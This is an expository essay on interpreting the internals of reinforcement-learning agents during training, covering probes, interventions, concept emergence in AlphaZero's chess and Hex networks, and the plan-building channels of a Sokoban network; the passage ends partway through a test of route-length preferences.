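# Reading the Internals of Reinforcement-Learning Agents as They Learn

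## The agent, its training and what can be read from it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, a scoring rule returns a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the agent so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. Most modern agents are neural networks, and training does not produce a description of what the network has learned. Interpretability researchers try to work this out by examining the numbers inside the network, not only the agent's behaviour. They can study a finished agent or a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the network's weights saved at different points in training.

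The puzzle game Sokoban illustrates why an agent's internals are worth reading. In a version common in research, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8×8 grid, and one careless push can make the level unsolvable. Suppose two checkpoints of a Sokoban agent earn the same reward. The earlier one might rely on reflexes, such as pushing a box towards a target whenever the way is clear. The later one might plan a route for every box before it moves, and reject any route that would trap a box. Despite earning the same reward, the two would probably behave differently on unfamiliar levels, and a planner that had learned the wrong goal would pursue it more competently than an agent relying on reflexes could.

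Further behavioural tests help somewhat. *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) proposes that a planning agent should learn from relatively little data and make good use of extra thinking time. It reports that an agent with no built-in planner solved considerably more Sokoban levels when given additional time before committing to a strategy. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, examined an agent of the same type and argue that such signs are only partial evidence of planning, because another mechanism could produce planning-like behaviour in Sokoban. Behaviour can also make useful computation look like indecision. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found a network that paces in cycles at the start of a level, which gives it extra computation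 before it commits.

Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. Checking all three conditions requires some knowledge of what training changes in the network and what researchers can measure there, because the agent's score is not enough.

### Reward, return and regret

At each step the agent is in some situation, called a state. It takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, which may be zero. The return is the total reward over an episode. Rewards are usually discounted, meaning each step of delay multiplies a reward by a number γ between 0 and 1, so earlier rewards count more.

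Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, used a maze in which a mouse moves around an 11×11 grid of open squares. The mouse receives a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 at every other step, so reaching it in T steps gives a return of γ^(T−1), where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.975, the return is about 0.80 for ten steps and 0.62 for twenty.

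The policy is the function that gives the probability of each action in a situation, and here the function is a neural network with weights w. Its expected return, averaged over starting positions and over the agent's own random choices, is R(w). The regret is the gap between that and the best achievable expected return:

G(w) = R_max − R(w)

If the shortest route on a level takes ten steps, a mouse that takes twenty has a regret of about 0.18. The maze has only 14,520 possible states, so Elliott and colleagues could calculate regret exactly. For a chess program or a language model, nobody knows R_max, so researchers use win rates and test scores instead.

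The mouse learned by REINFORCE, one of the simplest training rules. REINFORCE runs the current policy, records what happened, and then adjusts the weights to make each recorded action more probable, in proportion to the return that followed it. The rule doesn't refer to plans, goals or representations. Reward affects the network's internals only through behaviour, so any internal arrangement that produces well-rewarded actions is sufficient. This is why two checkpoints with equal scores can differ so much internally.

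Many agents also learn a value function, an estimate of the future reward from a given state. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the value of a state as the expected return from starting there and following the policy afterwards. The square beside the cheese gives no reward itself but has a high value because the cheese is one step away.

### Agents that search and agents that do not

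Some agents also have a model of the environment, which predicts what an action will lead to. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats this model as optional and separates model-based methods from model-free ones, which look for a good policy by trial and error without trying to learn a model. A model-free agent has no component built or trained explicitly to predict its environment, but its network may have learned to make such predictions anyway.

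AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, is the best-known agent that searches. Its model is the rules of the game. Its network takes in a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of how the game will end. Before each move, the program builds a tree of possible continuations. Each pass starts at the current position and moves down the tree, favouring moves that have led to good results so far and moves to which the network assigns a high probability but which the search has rarely tried. When the program reaches a position that isn't in the tree, it adds the position, runs the network on it, and uses the estimated outcome to update every position along the path. After many passes, the program prefers to play the moves it has visited most. Training teaches the network to predict those visit counts and the final result of the game, so the next search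 starts from better guesses.

This affects what we can learn by reading the network. AlphaZero plans in ordinary code that anyone can inspect, and the network's estimates guide that planning. In a model-free agent, any planning has to happen inside the network, where nothing marks it as planning.

Language models fit the same scheme. The situation is the text so far, and an action is the next token, which is a word or part of one. Developers start from a model that has already learned to predict text and have it write several answers to each problem. The grader that scores these answers may be a program that compares the result with a known solution or runs tests on code, or it may be a second model trained to imitate human ratings. In a common version of the method, the update makes the tokens of above-average answers more probable and those of below-average answers less probable. The score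 usually arrives once, at the end, so a lucky or irrelevant step in a good answer gets the same credit as the step that solved the problem. Bush and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, a language model that learned to reason mainly through reinforcement learning, as a case where self-correction emerged from this kind of training.

### Activations, probes and interventions

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using its weights and passes a new list to the next layer. These intermediate numbers, called activations, change with every input, while the weights stay fixed until the next training update. To read a checkpoint, researchers load its weights, run the network on a set of situations and record the activations.

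The next step is to choose a concept to look for, which is a defined property of a situation or of the agent's future behaviour. For Sokoban, Bush and colleagues defined a concept that labels each square with the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it (up, down, left or right), or "never" if the agent won't do so again. Researchers can fill in the labels only after the episode ends, so if the activations at an early step predict them, the network holds information about what the agent is going to do.

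A linear probe tests for this. It is trained to predict the concept from the activations by computing a weighted sum of them for each label and choosing the label with the highest sum. The simplest probes that Bush and colleagues used had only 160 parameters, one for each pairing of 32 activations with 5 labels. *Post-Hoc Approaches to Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents* argues that such a weak classifier has little capacity to compute the concept on its own, so its success must come from the activations. Bush and colleagues also trained probes on the raw picture of the board for comparison, because a good result might otherwise mean only that the concept was easy to predict from the position.

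Probes find only what researchers thought to define. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this approach with reverse engineering, which first splits the network into parts and then tries to work out what each part does. One tool for the splitting is the sparse autoencoder, a model that rewrites activations as combinations of a few directions from a large learned dictionary.

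A successful probe shows only that information is present. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. The probe may also have detected something that merely correlates with the concept. One safeguard is to train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels. A score of 90% on the real concept means very little if a probe trained on random labels scores 85%. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the network may store the concept in a form that a linear probe cannot detect.

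To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers intervene: they deliberately change activations or weights and watch the behaviour. If a probe has found a direction w in the activations h, they can delete whatever lies along it,

h′ = h − (h·w / |w|²) w

and see whether the agent gets worse at the task. They can also copy in activations from a different situation, or add a chosen direction to push the network towards some behaviour. In Sokoban the natural experiment is to rewrite the internal plan, meaning the represented future actions, and see whether the agent follows the new one. Bush and colleagues report that altering the plans did steer their agent.

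A change in behaviour after an intervention is good evidence of influence, but the absence of a change is weaker evidence against it, because the network may hold a second copy of the information or reach the same action another way. Even a clear change reveals little about how the computation works, because an added direction can disturb several features at once. Barez and colleagues warn against treating successful steering as an explanation.

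A full explanation requires much more. Sharkey and colleagues describe three stages: break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what the parts do and how they interact, then test the hypotheses. They want to understand the mechanism well enough to predict behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical aim with the network. One of their examples is a small network that learned to do modular addition (adding numbers that wrap around, as on a clock face) by a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. In the later of the two Sokoban checkpoints, a probe might find future pushes, and an intervention might show that the agent depends on them. A full explanation would also have to give the procedure that produces the route and predict where that procedure fails.

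### Four things called "values"

In this field, the word "value" refers to at least four things, and evidence about one can be poor evidence about another.

The designers' reward is a rule in the training code, which in the maze gives one point for reaching the cheese. The network does not receive this rule as an input and need not represent it.

The learned value function predicts reward, much as a chess player estimates the chances of winning. It does not measure whether winning is good. An agent can learn without a value function. Elliott and colleagues removed the value output from the network design they borrowed, and their mouse still learned to find the cheese.

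A policy's goal is whatever its behaviour is directed at, and it can differ from what earns reward. In one of the training runs that Elliott and colleagues describe, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. For part of training, the mouse headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could. Later it went straight to the cheese wherever it was. Both policies have zero regret on levels with the cheese in the corner, so those levels cannot show which goal the mouse has. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in situations unlike those in training.

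Values in the ordinary sense are what someone cares about across many situations, including what they would give up for it and what they would refuse to do. Whether a language model stays honest when a lie would score better is a question about values in this sense, and it hardly makes sense to ask it about a mouse in a grid. Value verification means establishing, to a stated standard, that an agent's goals and preferences are acceptable to the people relying on it, and this requires evidence about values in the ordinary sense. Experiments on game-playing agents can at best identify the goal a policy pursues, and drawing conclusions about anything like honesty from that goal requires a further argument.

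### Why the time course matters

A single checkpoint shows what a network contains at one moment, but not how it developed. Barez and colleagues repeat a warning from earlier work that researchers who analyse only the final checkpoint can mistake the function or origin of the structures they find. Reinforcement learning may make this worse. In *200 COP in MI*, a list of open research problems from around the end of 2022, Neel Nanda guessed that such training leaves behind "vestigial organs", machinery that was useful early on but is now obsolete. He said reinforcement learning was not his speciality, and testing his guess requires earlier checkpoints.

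With a series of checkpoints, researchers can also see the order in which changes happen during training. If information about future pushes appears in the network well before the agent starts to solve hard Sokoban levels, it may have helped make that improvement possible, but it can't have done so if it appears only afterwards.

The clearest case of internal change preceding a change in behaviour comes from outside reinforcement learning, in small networks trained on modular addition. As Barez and colleagues recount, such a network soon does well on its training examples, but its accuracy on new ones stays near chance for a long time before rising sharply. Researchers worked out the algorithm in the finished network, then measured the algorithm's components at earlier checkpoints and found that they had been growing gradually while test accuracy was still near chance. The researchers needed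 the finished network to know what to measure, so they found this growth in hindsight and did not predict the rise in accuracy. Nobody has shown that the quantitative findings carry over to the large-scale training of language models.

An agent's internals can also keep changing after its behaviour has settled. Elliott and colleagues found that late in training, the mouse's policy and regret barely changed while their estimate of the local learning coefficient, a measure of a solution's effective complexity, gradually fell. Barez and colleagues describe language models in which an algorithm persists while the components that implement it change. An explanation that holds at one checkpoint therefore needs checking again at the next.

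Changes between checkpoints are harder to interpret in an agent than in a network trained on a fixed dataset, because an agent generates its own experience, and a better player reaches positions that a weaker one never saw. If a concept appears in a later checkpoint but not an earlier one, the network may have become better at representing it, or the agent may have begun to meet situations where it matters. Running both checkpoints on the same set of situations helps to separate these explanations.

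If one change appears before another during training, that does not show that the first caused the second. A stronger test restarts training from a saved checkpoint more than once, changes a single factor, and compares the resulting agents. Nanda advised saving many checkpoints, fixing the random seed so that the run can be repeated exactly, and understanding the final agent reasonably well before trying to interpret the earlier ones.

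## Testing which concepts a network holds at each stage of training

A simple way to track what an agent learns internally is to choose a list of concepts, train a probe for each one at every checkpoint, and see when the probes start to succeed. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) did an early version of this in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, with agents that play Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to carry off each other's flags on randomly generated maps, and the agents receive only the pixels on their screens and the points they score. The researchers listed 200 yes-or-no features of the game, such as "Do I have the flag?" and "Will I be in the opponent's base soon?". They took the true answers from the game engine and used logistic regression, a linear probe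 for yes-or-no concepts, to predict each answer from the agent's internal state.

The probes succeeded first on features of the agent's own base, then on the opponent's base and on picking up the flag. Features involving tagging opponents or the teammate's situation came later. One of the harder features was whether both flags were lying away from their bases. The probe scored 91% on this feature, compared with 70% for a probe on a baseline agent that learned by self-play and 50% for guessing. The agents were not trained to predict any of these features.

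Jaderberg and colleagues say that an agent has knowledge of a feature if a regression of this kind predicts it accurately. The definition is easy to apply, but accurate prediction doesn't show whether the agent uses the information or how much of the accuracy is due to the probe. Two later studies of AlphaZero, one on chess and one on the board game Hex, applied the same idea with more controls.

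### A probe for every layer and checkpoint

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trained AlphaZero on chess for a million steps and saved the network every 1,000 steps. The network's main body has 20 blocks of layers, and each block outputs 16,384 activations. They probed only the network, not the search that normally runs on top of it.

McGrath and colleagues define a concept as any function that takes a chess position and returns a number. A simple one returns 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. They took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine that evaluates positions by adding up hand-written scores for features such as material, mobility and king safety. They programmed another 116 themselves, including forks, pins and many details of pawn structure. Then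 they drew positions from 100,000 human games, removed the duplicates and computed the concepts for each position to use as labels.

Next, they ran a checkpoint on these positions, recorded the activations of one layer and fitted a probe. For a concept with continuous values, such as mobility, the probe predicts w·z + b, where z is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Fitting the probe means finding the w and b that minimise

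(1/N) Σ (w·zₙ + b − cₙ)² + λ‖w‖₁ + λ|b|

Here cₙ is the true value of the concept in position n, and N is the number of training positions, which was 100,000 for continuous concepts. The first term is the average squared error. The second is the sum of the weights' absolute values, multiplied by λ, which sets how strongly large weights are penalized. This penalty pushes most of the weights to zero, which is why the probe is called sparse. Without it, a probe with 16,384 activations as inputs could fit chance patterns in the training positions. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe passes w·z + b through a function that maps it to a value between 0 and 1.

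They scored each continuous probe on 30,000 positions that it had not seen, using the coefficient of determination:

r² = 1 − Σ (cₘ − ĉₘ)² / Σ (cₘ − c̄)²

where ĉₘ is the probe's prediction for test position m and c̄ is the average value of the concept. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, they balanced the data so that guessing gives 50% accuracy, and then rescaled the accuracy so that 50% becomes 0 and 100% becomes 1. A probe that is right 90% of the time therefore scores 0.8.

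Repeating this for every layer and many checkpoints gives a grid of scores for each concept, with the layer on one axis and the training step on the other. McGrath and colleagues call this a what-when-where plot. Every score comes from the same positions from human games and the same fitting procedure, so a change in score must come from the network, not from changes in the positions the agent visits.

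Each plot contains two baselines, as McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) point out in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, the journal version of the study. Layer 0 is the raw input, so a high score there means that the concept is easy to read off the board. Step 0 is a network with random weights, so a high score there means that many random calculations on the position are enough to make the concept easy to predict. Only a rise above both baselines can be attributed to learning.

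A what-when-where plot measures how easily a very simple calculation can extract a concept from the network's activations. The network can't add information about a position, because everything a chess concept depends on is already in the input, but it can rearrange that information to make the concept easier to extract. Similarly, a photograph with its pixels scrambled by a known rule contains everything the original did, but it is much harder to use.

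### When chess concepts appeared, and where

Many concepts could barely be decoded from AlphaZero's network until about 32,000 steps, roughly 3% of the way through training, after which decoding accuracy rose quickly. Accuracy on Stockfish's total score for a position, which combines all its other scores, began to rise substantially after 16,000 steps. By 64,000 steps a probe on the tenth layer could predict this score with an r² above 0.75, and accuracy levelled off at around 128,000 steps. The probe predicted the score this well even though AlphaZero never saw a human game or a Stockfish evaluation in training.

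In the trained network, scores typically rose over the early layers and levelled off by about the tenth. Probes for whether the player is in check, or can capture the opponent's queen, improved gradually over these layers. This is partly because each step of the network's calculation combines information only from neighbouring squares, so the network needs several layers to work out that a bishop attacks something on the far side of the board.

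One concept that the network represented better and better from layer to layer, right to the end, was whether the opponent could checkmate in one move if it were their turn. To represent this, a network must account for the opponent's possible moves and their results. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network itself looks at least one move ahead, even though AlphaZero has a separate search for that purpose.

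Other concepts became less decodable. In well-trained networks, scores for three of Stockfish's evaluations peaked at an early layer and then dropped sharply: threats, material (the pieces each side has) and imbalance (which combinations of pieces each side has). The later layers may have used these quantities and discarded them, or stored them in a form that a linear probe can't read. A researcher who looked only at the last layer, a common shortcut, would have missed them.

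A concept related to material also became harder to predict from the later layers after 100,000 training steps. The 2021 version of the paper refers to the plot for imbalance, while the 2022 version names Stockfish's material score. In either case AlphaZero was still getting stronger, which shows that a falling score on a human concept can accompany better play. It is more likely that the network's own assessment of material moved away from the one the probe tested for than that the network was forgetting about material. Stockfish's evaluation contains many position-specific adjustments, and earlier analysts of AlphaZero's games had already argued that it judges material differently from Stockfish. McGrath and colleagues report a similar pattern for threats, where the match with Stockfish's function first improved and then weakened as AlphaZero became stronger.

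Some concepts never became decodable, and a disproportionate number of them involved pawns. One was the number of pawns on squares of the same colour as the player's only bishop.

### From concepts to the value estimate and the moves

A concept can be present in the activations without affecting the network's outputs, so McGrath and colleagues also looked at how concepts relate to AlphaZero's value function, which estimates the result of the game on a scale from −1 to 1. At each checkpoint they fitted

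v̂ = tanh(w·c + b)

where c is a list of concept scores for the position, v̂ is the predicted value estimate and tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. They chose the weights that minimised the average absolute difference between v̂ and the network's actual output. They also divided each concept by its standard deviation, which makes the weights comparable.

Material was the first concept to receive weight, at about 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed from 32,000 steps, around when probes could first decode many of these concepts from the activations. Space (how many safe squares a side has in the centre) came late and its weight stayed low, while imbalance received a small negative weight. A separate regression used only the difference in the number of each type of piece. By about 128,000 steps, its weights had settled close to the values beginners learn, with a rook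 worth about five pawns and a queen about nine.

This regression does not use the activations. It shows that the value estimate rises and falls with material across a set of human positions, which could happen even if the network computed something else correlated with material. The six concepts are presumably also correlated with one another, so the weight on each depends partly on which others are included in the regression.

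Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author of the study, looked at samples of 100 games between successive checkpoints before he had seen any of the quantitative results. He thought the version at 16,000 steps evaluated material only crudely and lost games because of it, while the version at 32,000 steps evaluated it soundly. In his view, the main improvement from 32,000 to 64,000 steps was in king safety, and from 64,000 to 128,000 it was in judging which attacks would succeed. His account roughly matches the order in the regression weights, which gives that order some independent support.

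Kramnik also thought that tactical skill came before positional skill. To test this, the team played successive checkpoints against each other from ten tactical openings and ten quieter ones. The checkpoint at 64,000 steps was stronger than the one at 32,000 by an estimated 365 rating points in the tactical openings and 343 in the quieter ones. From 64,000 to 128,000 steps, the estimated gains were 152 and 123 points. The gains were only slightly larger in the tactical openings, and McGrath and colleagues call this circumstantial evidence.

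The network's move preferences changed in the same period. They stayed close to uniform for the first 25,000 steps, and by 60,000 steps AlphaZero had found the standard openings. The combined probability it gave to four common replies to the king's pawn opening rose from 20% to 80%. So the network learned the basics of material before it learned the openings, and refining the openings took hundreds of thousands more steps.

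McGrath and colleagues repeated all the probes on a second training run from a different random seed and found that concepts developed in a very similar way. However, they compared only two runs, and both used the same training settings. They say that openings would appear at a different point in training if they refreshed the self-play networks more or less often, so figures such as 32,000 steps apply to this set-up and not to chess in general.

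Move preferences varied more between training runs than concepts did. In the Ruy Lopez chess opening, Black has two main replies of about equal merit. Of four training runs, two ended up giving one reply a probability of around 90%, and the other two gave the other reply a similar probability. The random seed can determine which of two similarly good moves the network comes to prefer.

### Whether the concept or the behaviour comes first

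Testing whether an agent can use a particular concept is easier in Hex than in chess, because most chess positions involve many concepts at once. In Hex, two players take turns placing pieces on a board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to build a connected chain between their own two sides. New players learn several standard patterns. The simplest is the bridge, in which a player has two pieces with two empty cells between them, and filling either cell would connect the pieces. If the opponent fills one cell, the player fills the other, so the connection is safe.

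In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) studied about twenty training checkpoints of an AlphaZero agent for 9×9 Hex. Jones had trained the agent for earlier work, and it won 92% of its games as the first player against a specialised Hex program. The team chose nine concepts. Seven are useful patterns, such as the bridge, and the other two are about cells that a player should leave alone, such as dead cells, which can't affect the result whoever fills them.

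For the probes, they generated 2,500 boards for each concept. One aim was to make the boards differ only in the concept, so they made boards without a bridge by moving the bridge's pieces to random places, which kept the number of pieces the same. For the behavioural tests, they built 100 boards per concept on which the agent must use the concept correctly to win. In the bridge test, the opponent fills one of the bridge's two empty cells, and the agent loses unless it fills the other.

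By the end of training, the agent passed the tests for all seven useful patterns. Most of the improvement came about halfway through. The full agent, with its search, began to pass before the network did on its own. Lovering and colleagues compared the first checkpoints at which behaviour and probe accuracy had each improved by 5% over their starting levels, and found that behaviour improved first. This was especially clear for the bridge and the three larger patterns in the interior of the board. They explain that the search discovers the winning move first, and that the network gradually comes to represent the pattern because it is trained to predict the search's choices.

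The exceptions were two patterns called ladders, in which one player chases another along the edge of the board. Probes could detect these easily, possibly because they can occur in few places on the board. Detecting them early in training is weak evidence about what the network had learned.

This result does not show that behaviour comes first in all agents. AlphaZero's search can find a winning reply a move or two away even when the network is of little help, so its behaviour can come first, but a model-free agent has no such search. The comparison also depends on the thresholds, since a 5% gain in games passed and a 5% gain in probe accuracy are not the same amount of learning. Well before the agent could pass the tests, the probability of the correct move had already begun to stand out from the alternatives.

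With dead cells, by contrast, the agent still made pointless moves in 25% of the tests at the end of training, and probes for the two concepts about cells to avoid were less successful than those for the useful patterns. The pointless moves don't necessarily mean that the agent failed to learn the concept, because its training rewarded winning but not winning quickly, so a wasted move in a won game carried no penalty. From one such position, the agent took longer than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. Because a behavioural test can reveal missing knowledge only if the agent has a reason to use that knowledge, Lovering and colleagues used forced positions to test the useful patterns. When they tried positions where the agent could also win by a slower route, it passed less often.

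The Hex results also complicate the idea that agents learn simple things first. That idea fits the results from chess, where material came before king safety, and from Capture the Flag, where the agents' own base came before the opponent's. But the Hex network seems to have learned the layout of the board no earlier than the patterns on it, although it has to learn which cells are next to each other from scratch. Lovering and colleagues compared the weights that the first layer attaches to each cell. Neighbouring cells began to look similar only about halfway through training, around when the probes for the patterns improved and after the first improvements in behaviour.

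Probes worked best in the final layers when a pattern was already connected to both edges, so that using it would win the game, and in the middle layers when the same pattern was only useful in the longer term. The same difference appeared in smaller networks with two and four layers. Lovering and colleagues suggest that concepts that bear directly on the next move are represented closer to the output, but they did not test this.

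### How far decoding supports a claim of knowledge

All of these findings depend on the inference that if a probe can predict a concept, the network has that concept. This inference can fail in several ways, and researchers have a standard remedy for most of them.

A concept may be easy to predict from almost anything. In the chess study, a probe could recover the number of pieces each player had from the raw input and from every layer at every stage of training. Such a score isn't evidence of learning, and comparing it with scores from the raw input and an untrained network exposes the problem. The difference between the two players' material was more informative because it became predictable only after training, and was more predictable in deeper layers.

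The probe may also be succeeding by its own efforts. The usual remedy is a control task, such as the random labels described earlier. Barez and colleagues trace the idea to work by Hewitt and Liang in 2019 and give the result as a difference:

selectivity = accuracy on the concept − accuracy on the control task

A lot depends on the choice of control. McGrath and colleagues gave each position a random number as the target, and their probes scored zero everywhere. But the test positions had fresh random numbers, which no probe could predict except by luck, so the result rules out mistakes in the procedure but doesn't measure how much the probe itself contributes. Lovering and colleagues used a more demanding control. They rearranged the cells of every board in the same way, moving each cell to a new place, and trained probes on the network's response to the shuffled boards. These boards contain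 all the original information but make no sense as Hex. The ladder patterns had low selectivity on this test, so the ease of detecting them meant little.

A more complex probe makes the problem worse, because it can compute the concept itself from simpler information. Barez and colleagues cite a 2025 result that a sufficiently complex mapping can make even a randomly initialised network appear to implement an algorithm of the researcher's choice. They recommend starting with the simplest probe and being cautious about concepts that only a nonlinear probe can find. Researchers can also score probes on accuracy and complexity together, as Voita and Titov proposed in 2020, so that a concept counts as more strongly encoded if a simpler probe can extract it.

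Simple probes have the opposite weakness and can miss information the network holds. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a network that marks a capturable queen by activating the unit for the queen's square. A sparse probe may put weight only on the squares where queens are most often captured and miss the rest. This may be why the probes did so badly on pawn concepts, since there are more pawns than any other kind of piece and they are spread over more squares.

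The same weakness can distort estimates of when a network learns a concept. Jaderberg and colleagues found that, after 45,000 games, information about whether the teammate was holding the flag was spread over many neurons. By about 200,000 games, a single neuron signalled it. A sparse probe, which has a strong penalty on its weights, would probably score higher at the later checkpoint, even if an ordinary linear probe did equally well at both. A rise in a sparse probe's score can therefore mean that the network has reorganised information it already held. Fitting probes with different penalties at each checkpoint would help to distinguish this from learning something new.

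A middling score is particularly hard to interpret, because no value of r² marks the point at which a concept becomes present. This is a serious problem with only one checkpoint. Across a series of checkpoints, a sharp jump from near zero is better evidence than any single score. Looking at the errors can also help. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where their probe for Stockfish's total score was most wrong. In all 12 where the probe was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen, often in the middle of an exchange of queens. Stockfish doesn't need its evaluation to cover such positions, because its search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through, so its network's evaluation has to account for the moves that follow. The probe's errors therefore partly reflected a real difference between the two programs.

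Barez and colleagues note that a probe trained at one checkpoint works less well at another because the network's internal directions drift. Training a new probe at each checkpoint, as the chess study did, avoids this problem but hides the drift. A flat line on a what-when-where plot means that the concept remained accessible, though the network may have changed how it represents that concept.

The most important limitation is that a network can hold information without using it. McGrath and colleagues say that their probes measure correlation, and Lovering and colleagues did not test whether errors in representing a pattern lead to errors in playing it. If a network passes a behavioural test at the same checkpoint where a probe succeeds, that suggests it uses the information the probe found, but the behaviour could rely on something else.

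Researchers can address this by changing the network's activations rather than the position on the board. Chess concepts are so entangled that changing the position can alter several at once. For example, if a queen is shielding its own king from attack, moving the queen out of danger of capture also puts the king in check. Deleting the probe's direction from the activations tests whether the network needs the information, while copying in the activation from a position that has the concept tests whether the information is enough to change the move. The network may hold a second copy of the information, so researchers can fit a new probe after each deletion and delete again until no linear probe succeeds. Both deleting and copying can push the network into a state that never occurs in normal play, so a fair comparison would include deletions of the same size in random directions.

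Running these tests at every checkpoint would show when the network began to depend on each concept, as well as when a probe could first detect it. Neither AlphaZero study measured when this dependence began.

Such remedies don't help with concepts that nobody thought to label. McGrath and colleagues also broke each layer's activations into 36 recurring patterns without using any labels. They could recognise some, such as the number of enemy pieces that can move to each square, but most of those in the later layers remain unexplained. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* searches the network for chess concepts that humans do not yet have.

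## How a learned planning algorithm works inside the network

A probe can reveal which route a Sokoban agent will take before it moves, but not how the network found that route or on which levels its planning method will fail. To answer those questions, researchers have to work out how the network's weights change the plan from one moment to the next. Such a description can also predict behaviour nobody has observed yet, such as which of two routes the agent will choose on a specially designed level.

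*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes much of this computation in one network, which learned Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning over two billion steps of play. An earlier study examined the same network's pacing.

### The channels that hold the plan

The network has three layers and runs through all of them three times before each action. Each pass is called a tick. Each layer's state consists of 32 channels, which are grids with one number for each square of the board. These numbers carry over between ticks and between actions, so the network can build a plan gradually.

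Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels and found that 59 of them hold parts of a path. In a box-right channel, for instance, a high number on a square means that the agent will push any box on that square to the right. Of these path channels, 20 cover box movements in one direction, 10 cover the agent's own movements and 29 combine several directions. Of the other 37 channels, eight mark targets, boxes or the agent, eight hold the next action, and 21 are ones the researchers couldn't interpret.

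Short-term path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and long-term ones cover moves from 10 to 50 steps ahead. The network needs both when two boxes will cross the same square in different directions. The later push stays in a long-term channel until the first push is over, then moves to a short-term one.

To test whether the agent relies on these channels, the team erased what the channels had stored over earlier steps but let the network recompute whatever it could from a single observation. Doing this to all 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the gap.

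The team also edited channels to change the action the agent was about to take. Edits to the box-movement channels succeeded 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for edits based on a linear probe, and the margins of error overlap. For the agent's own movements, channel edits succeeded 53.2% of the time and probe-based edits 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes did worse because they also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

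### How the network builds a path and acts on it

The network updates its channels with convolution kernels, which are small grids of weights that it applies in the same way around every square. Some kernels respond to the picture of the board and place the first activations beside boxes and targets. Others, called plan extension kernels, lengthen these fragments one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In simplified form, the update for a box-right channel along one row of the board is

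r′(x) = φ(a·r(x−1) + b·r(x+1) + s(x))

where r(x) is the activation at square x and φ keeps the result within a fixed range. The weight a extends a path forwards from a box, and b extends it backwards from a target. The term s(x) collects the contributions of the board itself, which are positive where a path can start and negative where it has to stop, such as at a wall. Separate kernels copy activation from one direction's channel to another's, so that a path can turn a corner. Their weights are smaller than those for going straight, which makes the network favour straight paths.

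The same kernels also remove bad paths. When a path runs into a wall, the activation there becomes negative, and the kernels carry the negative value back along the path until an alternative can take over. To check this, the team forced the negative values to be positive. On one 20×20 level, the network then planned a route straight through a wall. Across 512 levels, the same edit to long-term channels stopped the network from erasing the neighbouring part of the path in 85.1% of cases, compared with 48.9% for short-term channels. Negative values in short-term channels also help to suppress competing paths, which may explain the lower figure.

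That suppression is winner-takes-all. Each direction's short-term channels strengthen themselves and weaken those of the other directions on the same square, so a small early advantage grows until one direction remains.

Taufeeque and colleagues trace these mechanisms on a level where a box can reach its target by two equally good routes, down then right or right then down. Counting game steps and ticks from zero, the plan develops as follows:

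- At step 0, tick 1, both routes are already visible in the channels, and "down" and "right" have similar activations on the box's square.
- Over the next few ticks, the extension kernels lengthen both routes from both ends and join the straight segments at the corners.
- At step 1, tick 2, "down" wins on the box's square. The tie breaks because the "down" channels reinforce themselves slightly more strongly than the "right" channels do.
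- By step 2, tick 1, the kernels have finished extending the plan.

The network outputs an action after every third tick, so it had already output one action before it settled on a route. When the team deleted the weights between the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

To push the box down, the agent has to stand above it. An agent-down channel therefore copies the box-down activation one square higher, and the agent channels use their own extension kernels to connect the agent to that square. Four more channels, one for each direction, pick out the move at the agent's current position. Another four spread this signal across the whole grid, and the final layers use it to choose the action. After the agent moves, the new picture of the board cancels the part of the plan the agent has just carried out.

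### Testing the description, and what it leaves out

Taufeeque and colleagues think that short routes usually win simply because their two ends meet sooner. They found no sign that longer paths have weaker activations, even though the training reward deducts 0.1 for every step. To test their explanation, they started the network with two partly built routes, of 7 and 13 moves, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When they left the longer route three squares short and the shorter one two squares short, the network chose the shorter one.

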